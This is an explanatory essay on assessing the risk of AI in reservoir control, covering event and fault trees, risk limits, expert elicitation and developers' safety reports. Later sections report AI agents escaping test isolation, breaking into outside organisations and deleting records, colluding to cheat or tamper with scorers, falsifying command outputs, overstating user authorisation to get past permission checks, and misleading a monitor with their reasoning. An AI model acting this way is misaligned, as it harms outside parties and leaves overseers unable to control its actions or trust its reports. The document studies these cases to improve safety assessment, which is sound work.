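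Assessors should give repeated small fixes the same attention. Suppose the reservoir's staff have recalibrated one sensor five times, added three exceptions to the AI system's rules, and learned to ignore a certain alarm on wet mornings. Each may be trivial, but the assessor should list them together and check whether they have a common explanation, such as a model that no longer fits the reservoir.

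SB 833 would have let an agency assign all this work to one employee. One person is unlikely to understand flood hydraulics, control equipment, cybersecurity and machine learning, and FERC no longer expects a single dam consultant to have a similar range of expertise. A small agency can't hire a specialist in each field, but several agencies that use the same product could share a team and much of the analysis. Each agency would still have to examine its own gates, staff and downstream towns.

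Evidence is harder to get for an AI review than for a dam review. The department at Oroville had the geology reports and could have reread them at any time. A water agency that buys an AI system may never have seen how the developer trained the model or where it failed in testing. The agency can recheck an old assumption about the model only if its contract gives it access to that evidence or it can run the tests itself.

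## How can the likelihood of a rare disaster be estimated?

In October 2023 a US executive order told the federal agencies that help protect critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments. The US Government Accountability Office (2024), or GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared them with six activities it had drawn from federal guidance. Its report, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, gives these results:

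| Activity | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify the uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None measured both the size and the probability of harm |
| Identify safeguards | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match safeguards to risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

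Only one assessment included likelihoods. The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, how quickly AI was changing and a lack of data for the omissions. Most had also followed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) template that left out likelihoods, levels of risk and links between safeguards and risks. A new template in August 2024 filled some of these gaps but didn't fully cover likelihood.

GAO recommended that DHS fill the remaining gaps quickly. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In July 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS says nobody can develop sector assessments until the government completes an infrastructure policy review under a March 2025 executive order.

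GAO thinks the agencies failed to match safeguards to risks partly because they hadn't evaluated the level of risk. That explains only some of the failure, since the reservoir agency can match a second gauge to the risk of a jammed sensor without knowing any probabilities. But it needs some idea of likelihood to decide whether to buy the gauge or a better siren first.

### Why past experience isn't enough

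The agency can't estimate this likelihood from its own history. If a reservoir has run for 20 years without a disaster, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for clean samples gives an upper limit of 3/20 per year, or about one disaster every seven years. To show from experience alone that disasters happen less than once in 5,000 years, the agency would need 15,000 years without one. A thousand identical reservoirs could accumulate that record in 15 years, but the supplier would have replaced the AI model many times by then.

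Analysts usually break the disaster into steps that happen often enough to measure. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. The analyst estimates a probability for each branch and multiplies the probabilities along the path that ends in disaster.

Suppose the AI system makes two proposals a year that would send a dangerous surge of water past a campsite. Operators miss 1 in 10 of them, as in the planted-fault test. The agency also has an interlock, a device that blocks any gate opening if the calculated flow is too high. The interlock fails 1 time in 1,000. People are in the water's path 5% of the time.

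| Step | Chance | How often events get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system makes a dangerous proposal | 2 a year | Twice a year |
| An operator approves it | 1 in 10 | Once in 5 years |
| The interlock fails to block it | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 5,000 years |
| People are in the way | 1 in 20 | Once in 100,000 years |

The last line means that the chance of a disaster in any one year is 1 in 100,000, but the first disaster could still happen soon.

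### When one fault defeats two safeguards

Multiplying the chances in the table assumes that the operators and the interlock fail independently. But both may rely on the same level sensor, because the flow through a gate depends on the depth of water behind it. If the sensor reads too low, the AI system will propose too wide an opening, and the operators and the interlock will both calculate a flow that looks safe.

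Suppose this happens with 1 in 50 dangerous proposals. The calculation becomes 2 × 1/50 × 1/20, which is 1 disaster in 500 years. Over 20 years of operation, the chance of a disaster rises from about 0.02% to 4%.

The earlier figure for the interlock may have come from the manufacturer testing the mechanism thousands of times with correct level readings and finding that it sticks once in 1,000. That figure could be right for the mechanism, but it was a mistake to treat it as the failure rate of the whole safeguard. A fault tree can expose such mistakes. It starts from a failure and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" or "or". Under "the interlock fails", the analyst would write "the mechanism sticks or the level reading is wrong". Under "the operator approves", the analyst would write "the operator is careless or the level reading is wrong". The tree then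 shows that a wrong level reading can cause both.

The figure of 1 in 50 is the share of *dangerous proposals* that come from a bad reading, which can be much larger than the share of time the sensor is wrong. A sensor that is wrong for nine hours a year, or 0.1% of the time, could cause a large share of the dangerous proposals, because bad readings lead the AI system to make them.

The two calculations also give different advice about what to improve:

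| Change | Years per disaster if failures are independent | Years per disaster with the shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 500 |
| Make the interlock's mechanism ten times more reliable | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Halve the share of faults that operators miss | 200,000 | 500 |
| Give the interlock its own sensor | 100,000 | About 42,000 |

The last figure assumes that the new sensor is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently of the old one. An agency that relied on the first calculation might spend its money on a better mechanism and gain almost nothing. It can find out which calculation applies by isolating the gate, feeding a false level reading into the system and checking whether the interlock detects the error.

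Other steps can depend on each other too. If the AI system makes its dangerous proposals mostly on hot afternoons, when farms need water and the campsite is full, people might be in the way 40% of the time instead of 5%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be linked also grows quickly, from ten in a model with five uncertain quantities to 45 in a model with ten.

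### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is "more than one in five thousand per annum". If the surge would kill at least 50 campers, the first calculation, which overlooks the shared sensor, puts the risk 20 times below this limit, and the second, which accounts for the sensor, puts it ten times above.

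The limit is still in use. HSE says on its current page about how it regulates that it still relies on the framework and that the principles haven't changed, but that the framework isn't guidance for the organisations it regulates. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework onto web pages and did not intend to change its principles. However, the 2001 document described some of its criteria for multiple deaths as under review, and called them guidelines to interpret with common sense rather than rigid benchmarks.

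The reservoir agency has three reasons to be careful with the figure. HSE based it on what ministers had considered just tolerable for the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and warned that it might not be valid for different risks such as "flooding from a burst dam". The limit also applies to a whole industrial activity, so five separate scenarios at the reservoir, each with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year, would add up to 1 in 4,000 and exceed the limit.

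Even when a risk is below the limit, HSE expects organisations to keep reducing it until further measures aren't reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed that a risk to many people became "broadly acceptable" only at about a hundredth of the intolerable level. For 50 deaths, that would be around 1 in 500,000 a year, so even a risk as low as the agency's first result would have to be reduced further where reasonably practicable.

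HSE also has limits on the risk to an individual, which matter when a disaster would kill fewer than 50 people. For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An angler who spends 1% of the year below the dam, and would have an even chance of surviving a surge, faces a risk of 1 in a million a year if the safeguards are independent, but 1 in 5,000 if they share a sensor, which is twice the upper limit.

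SB 53 uses a similar death toll to define catastrophic risk but sets no frequency limit. A California agency that wants a numerical limit has to choose one and defend it. The choice would be more credible if the agency made it before doing the calculation.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Event trees and fault trees are the main tools of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. Its first large-scale use was a 1975 study of American reactors, according to Jackson and colleagues. The method suits a reservoir gate fairly well, because the agency can list the sensors, motors and people involved and test most of them.

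Estimating risk from the failure rates of components works much less well for a general-purpose AI model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, and combine their known failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with separate failure rates. The network may also fail in ways nobody has anticipated.

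The adaptation has three parts. The assessor first searches for hazards by examining four aspects of the system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act), and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor asks what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. At the reservoir, for example, the assessor might imagine that the same model could command every gate directly. The assessor also looks separately for harm from incompetence, such as misjudging a storm, and from competence, such as storing water so efficiently that the reservoir has no room for floodwater.

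Next, the assessor traces each hazard step by step to the people it could harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Finally, the assessor places the likelihood and severity in broad bands, usually a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over precision because they consider a mediocre answer to the right question better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This seems sensible for a first assessment, since the problem at Oroville was also a dismissed scenario rather than an imprecise number. But broad bands don't correct errors in the tree. The reservoir's two results differ by a factor of 200, so an assessor who overlooked the shared sensor would choose a band at least two places too low.

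### Asking experts

Some steps have no test data, such as how often someone will try to attack the reservoir, so estimates for them usually come from expert judgement. The 2025 paper *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* argues that early AI risk models will have to rely heavily on expert judgement, and notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses it.

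The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of cyberattacks, including attempts to disrupt infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, experts judge how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. The reservoir agency could likewise ask how often the interlock fails when an operator has already missed the fault, which would make its staff more likely to think of the shared sensor.

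Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the figures in one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers used an AI system to simulate five different experts and produce estimates for all nine models.

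In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage. It fell in the other two, but this seems to be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data and so left out some of the extreme losses. Where the researchers could compare human and simulated experts, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

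The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its starting value, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The estimates also go out of date quickly. According to the simulated experts, the AI of October 2025 couldn't yet help much with sophisticated attacks on large infrastructure, but models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

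An agency can correct expert estimates as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian method, which treats an expert's probability as a degree of belief and combines it with new data. Suppose an engineer believes that the interlock fails 1 time in 1,000, and the agency gives this opinion the weight of 1,000 tests with one failure. During the year, the agency runs 500 real tests and sees two failures. The new estimate is 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500. If the agency had given the opinion ten times the weight, the estimate would be 12 in 10,500, or 1 in 875. The agency should therefore record the weight as well as the opinion, especially since experts may overestimate the risk of failures that were recently in the news.

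### Are such numbers worth having?

Critics object that these calculations are falsely precise. The probabilities for a sensor come from data on thousands of similar sensors, but those for a new AI system may come from a handful of guesses. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that detailed models could give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. Nobody can check the results against real cases either, because no AI catastrophe of the kind the models describe has happened.

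The objection is stronger for systems that change, either because the supplier replaces the model or because the system adapts during use. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. This is a serious difficulty for an AI agent with broad access, but a smaller one for a fixed model that only proposes gate settings.

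A deliberate attack raises these probabilities. An attacker who falsifies the shared sensor's readings defeats both the operators and the interlock, so their combined failure rate rises from 1 in 50 to close to 1. The attacker can also wait until the campsite is full, which raises the 5% to 100%. The whole calculation then depends on how often someone gets into the network and wants to cause a flood, which the agency has little basis for estimating.

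People made similar objections to publishing estimates for nuclear power. In a document on nuclear risks, HSE acknowledged that many experts considered the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for the public to understand, but argued that people ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how organisations control them. Murray and colleagues add that a published number lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is hard with words like "unlikely".

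An agency can't avoid estimating the likelihood of a rare disaster when it decides whether to pay for a safeguard. Suppose a separate sensor costs $200,000, lasts ten years and would prevent a disaster that does $100 million of harm. If the agency declines to buy it because of the cost, it is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 1 in 5,000 a year. Others can challenge that judgement more easily if the assessment states the number.

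This shows that a rough estimate is better than a hidden one, but it doesn't justify a precise figure or show that a number is good enough to declare a system safe. Numbers are more trustworthy for comparing options, because an error that affects every option equally leaves their order unchanged. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard helps most. When the models also give different answers about the safeguard, as the two reservoir calculations do, the agency has found an assumption worth testing.

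Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto all contributed to the workshop paper, so the field's main critics are also the people building its methods. This makes their warnings more convincing but their praise for each other's work somewhat less so.

### Ranges

An obvious improvement is to give a range for each quantity instead of a single value. For the original tree, with independent safeguards, the agency might choose:

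| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals a year | 1 | 4 |
| Share that operators miss | 3% | 22% |
| Interlock failure rate | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Share of time people are in the way | 2% | 10% |

Multiplying all the low values gives 1 disaster in 5 million years, and multiplying all the high ones gives 1 in about 3,400 years. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws here come from lognormal distributions, a common choice for estimates that could be off by several times. If the errors are unrelated and each range covers 95% of the possibilities, 95% of the results fall between about 1 disaster in 20,000 years and 1 in 840,000 years.

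The 1 in 500 figure is far outside that range because the ranges account for wrong values within the tree but not for the missing shared sensor. As with the hazard analysis, a second team should therefore draw its own tree before seeing the first, and the agency should publish both results if they differ. Assumptions such as "the interlock has its own sensor" can go on the same list as the dismissed scenarios.

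### When nobody knows the probability

If the agency can't defend a probability, it can replace it with the worst possible value. Here is the reservoir's tree with one or both safeguards assumed to fail every time:

| Safeguards the agency counts on | One disaster in |
|---|---|
| Operators and interlock | 100,000 years |
| Interlock only | 10,000 years |
| Operators only | 100 years |
| Neither | 10 years |

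The second row holds however closely the failures of the operators and the interlock are linked, because the two can't fail together more often than the interlock fails. So if the agency has a good estimate of how often the interlock fails, from tests with its real sensor and under realistic faults, it doesn't need to know how the two interact. The table also shows that nearly all the claimed safety comes from the interlock, so the interlock should get most of the testing.

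Worst-case values matter most when the agency compares its result with a limit. An event tree covers only the scenarios that someone thought of, so the total from all the trees is probably too low. Jackson and colleagues say that many current models are lower bounds in this sense. A lower bound above the limit shows that a system is too dangerous, but one below the limit doesn't show that it is safe enough, because the true risk could be higher. Using a worst-case bound for each scenario helps, but the total still omits scenarios that aren't on the list.

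For attacks and for wholly new kinds of failure, even the worst-case frequency may be a guess. The agency can then rank scenarios by the greatest harm they could credibly cause and use that alone to decide how much work to put into each. HSE's withdrawn guide for chemical sites suggested the maximum number of potential deaths as one way to choose the depth of analysis. The reservoir agency might require a full analysis and at least two safeguards with no shared parts for any scenario that could kill ten people, however unlikely it seems.

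HSE's 2001 document warns that decisions based on worst cases can systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose disproportionate costs. People can imagine a way for almost any fault to kill ten people, so the agency has to explain why a scenario is physically credible. Assessors can also underestimate severity, as at Oroville, where reviewers looked only for an uncontrolled release of the reservoir.

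Severity screening can't show that the risk is low, and the assessment shouldn't imply otherwise. For an attack on the level sensor, an entry might read: "The likelihood is unknown. An attack could kill 60 people if the campsite is full. The interlock now has its own sensor on a separate network. We fed it false readings in March and it blocked all 40 dangerous commands." Readers can't compare this entry with a limit of 1 in 5,000, but they can see what would have to go wrong and which safeguard the agency has tested.

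## What changes when the system is built on a general-purpose AI model?

So far, the reservoir's AI system could have been a specialised program that only proposes gate settings. Suppose the supplier rebuilds it around a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT. The operators can then ask it questions in ordinary English, and it can read weather bulletins and maintenance emails, run calculations and draft work orders. The model can also write software, find security flaws and answer questions about viruses, abilities the agency never asked for.

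A water agency can't assess those extra abilities itself. It employs no virologists and has no access to the versions of the model without safeguards that developers use for such tests, so it has to rely on the developer's own assessment. The largest developers publish long assessments, but these mostly cover disasters very different from a flood.

### The risks that come with the model

Developers mainly check whether people could use the model to help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and whether the model itself could take harmful actions, such as breaking into a computer system to finish a task.

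People who misuse a model threaten the reservoir from outside, even if the agency uses no AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with suitable tools and access, the model can break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, without step-by-step human direction. An agency that in 2025 estimated the frequency of attacks on its network should redo that estimate.

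The model could take harmful action from inside the agency's own control room. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. These scenarios were artificial, so they show that models can act this way but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

### A developer's assessment, step by step

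Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, with each release. Its *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the same trained model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations. The part on chemical and biological weapons shows the steps most clearly.

The assessment starts from two threat scenarios. In one, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. In the other, a well-resourced team develops a new one.

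Each scenario has a capability threshold that defines how much help from the model would be too much. The model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help such people, and the one for new weapons if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. Neither threshold is a number, so someone has to judge whether the test results meet it.

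Anthropic then tested the model in several ways:

- Specialists worked with it on attack scenarios and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4.
- Five teams of biologists and AI experts had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise.
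- On two long automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.

Anthropic ran several of these tests on an earlier version that it had trained without the usual refusals, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

The next step is to check whether the safeguards would stop someone from using the ability. Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers, programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. It also controls who gets an exemption, pays people who report weaknesses, and protects the model from theft. Testers look for "jailbreaks", or ways of getting past the safeguards. They found none of critical severity in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

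A test like this can't help if the safeguard isn't running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. The company's earlier rating had therefore understated the risk from known weapons.

Anthropic then assumed that Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold for known weapons, and called the risk that remained with safeguards low but "still not negligible". It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model doesn't cross the threshold for new weapons, because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

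The final step is deciding how to release the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. It also restricted advanced biology research that could be used for good or harm, even though the model was below the threshold for new weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions about weapons.

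An operator should read the definitions before the ratings. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour as low, but that rating is based on a scenario in which a model's actions "raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The scenario doesn't include a flood that kills 60 campers, so the rating could be accurate and still provide no evidence about the gate.

OpenAI uses a similar process. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*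 (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a model is safe enough, which a list of test results doesn't do. It sets out a main claim, the smaller claims that support it and the evidence for each, so readers can see which piece of evidence the conclusion depends on.

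In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

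Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a comparable argument about the models' own behaviour in eight numbered claims. The third is that a serious, widespread and undiscovered tendency to cause harm is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, each of which justifies only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and the results of their behavioural tests.

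Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. But if models recognise tests and behave better in them, the clean record of earlier models and the clean results of the new one could both be misleading for the same reason, much as one faulty sensor could cause both the reservoir's operators and its interlock to fail. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

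An operator would want both OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's. In OpenAI's, the argument comes before a particular decision, so no new model can go without one. Anthropic's risk report covers all the company's models on one date, which makes the total risk easier to see.

### How often developers renew their reports

Anthropic published one of these risk reports in February 2026 and the next in August. The August report covers its models as of 15 July. Between reports, the system card for each new model explains how that model changes the latest report's assessment. Anthropic has since released new models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the November release. A customer can therefore find tests of the exact model it uses, but the full analysis of the safeguards may be several months older than the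 model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company carries out the risk assessments that California and the EU require. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months and updates it sooner if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Like the yearly reviews in state law, this review covers the company's procedure, not its evidence about a particular model.

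### What the tests can show

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work is to watch them try. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant.

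This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists. But only about nine people in total completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, even a doubling of the success rate. The models it tested are also out of date. The tests in Anthropic's system card use a current model, but they measure plans and answers instead of laboratory work.

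Anthropic's testers also found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, made errors of a factor of ten or more, and supplied figures that turned out to be guesses. It dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then readily revised the plan. People who knew the subject caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. The problem may be worse in the version without refusals, which most of the testers used. Similar errors could arise outside biology, for example when an operator asks the model how fast to lower the reservoir.

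Some tests have become too easy to be informative. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguishes between strong models and its targets are simulated people.

Outside tests can be narrow too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). It had access for ten business days, used five tasks and looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Customers should not treat METR's test as a verdict on the model's general safety.

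### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards and isolated them from the outside world. The agents got around the isolation and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

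METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false command outputs, although the ones the investigators saw were obvious trial runs. The investigators only rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive people.

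After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and published a fuller analysis in September. In every case, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

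- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. When researchers reran parts of the exercise, it usually carried on.
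- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly stated they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on those statements. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

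Better isolation would have prevented all four cases, but it wouldn't have been enough in a separate one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Had earlier assessments foreseen this?

Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical and then found reasons to do it. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Both examples were in earlier system cards, so a careful reader would have known the type of problem but not how serious it could become.

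The company acknowledges that its pre-release tests showed no sign of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. Testers had overlooked this combination, which was easy to create by accident.

As at Oroville, some of the evidence was already in the files. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but nobody discovered it until August, even though Anthropic's February risk report concentrated on that model. A July search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed the incident because the AI agents Anthropic used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

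OpenAI may also have had an earlier warning. Greenblatt reports that, according to the company, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The investigators didn't examine that period or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so they couldn't establish who should have noticed.

Anthropic has since raised its rating of catastrophic risk from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low". The correction is reasonable, but the earlier rating had reassured customers for months.

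A model's written reasoning can mislead an AI system that supervises it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an AI monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour after the event, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning described the surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. If the reservoir agency uses a second AI system to check the first, it should give the second system the sensor readings and the proposed setting, but not the first system's explanation.

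### When a model recognises a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's ordinary behaviour if the model can detect that it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will behave better during the test than it normally does. For example, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

The 2026 incidents show that a model can also behave worse because it has concluded, perhaps wrongly, that nothing is real. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

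Anthropic built several simulations to see whether other models would repeat the behaviour:

| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident | About 80% of runs | About 30% | About 30% |
| Attempt to leave the isolated environment during programming work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

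The newer models did better, but the 30% is hard to interpret because, in the recreation of the incident, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. In a real system, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the scenario. An assessor who ran only the second test would have found nothing wrong with Mythos 5.1, and one who ran only the third would have cleared Mythos 5, even though it had already attacked real organisations by another route.

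*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. The company considers building tests that predict behaviour in real use an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, an operator should treat a good result as evidence about the tested conditions and design its equipment so that unexpected model behaviour can't move the gate.

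### What the operator can take over and what it must test

The reservoir agency can use the developer's report to answer questions about the model that the agency could never answer itself, such as whether the model helps with weapons, how well its safeguards withstand attack and what bad behaviour the developer has seen. The agency can also use the report to find scenarios for its hazard analysis. For example, if a model has misrepresented what a user authorised, the analysts should ask what that would look like in the control room.

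Some suppliers provide much less safety evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and its highest overall grade to Anthropic. A failing grade is a reason to ask the supplier for more evidence, though a good grade doesn't mean the model is suitable for a dam.

The agency has to test everything that depends on its own set-up:

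| Subject | What the developer may have tested | What the agency should test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model's use of standard software | What the system does when its flow calculator crashes or the forecast is six hours old |
| Permissions | How often the model exceeds its limits | Whether the gate controller refuses a forbidden command |
| Data | Resistance to hidden instructions in standard tests | Hidden instructions in the agency's own bulletins, emails and work orders |
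| Users | Answers to harmful and harmless requests | Whether tired operators notice a confident wrong answer |
| Physical consequences | Usually nothing | What each wrong setting does downstream |

Permissions need the most care. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. If that rate applied to the reservoir's 35,040 proposals, the agency could see as many as three or four cases a year. The real rate may be very different, because the model has different tasks and fewer opportunities at the reservoir. The interlock should work whatever the model does, and the model should have no means of changing it.

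The incidents suggest another test, in which the agency could simulate a flood where every permitted gate setting breaks some rule. A well-behaved system would report the conflict and call an engineer. If the system instead alters a limit or a sensor correction to make the conflict disappear, the agency has found a form of recklessness before it can cause damage in a real flood.

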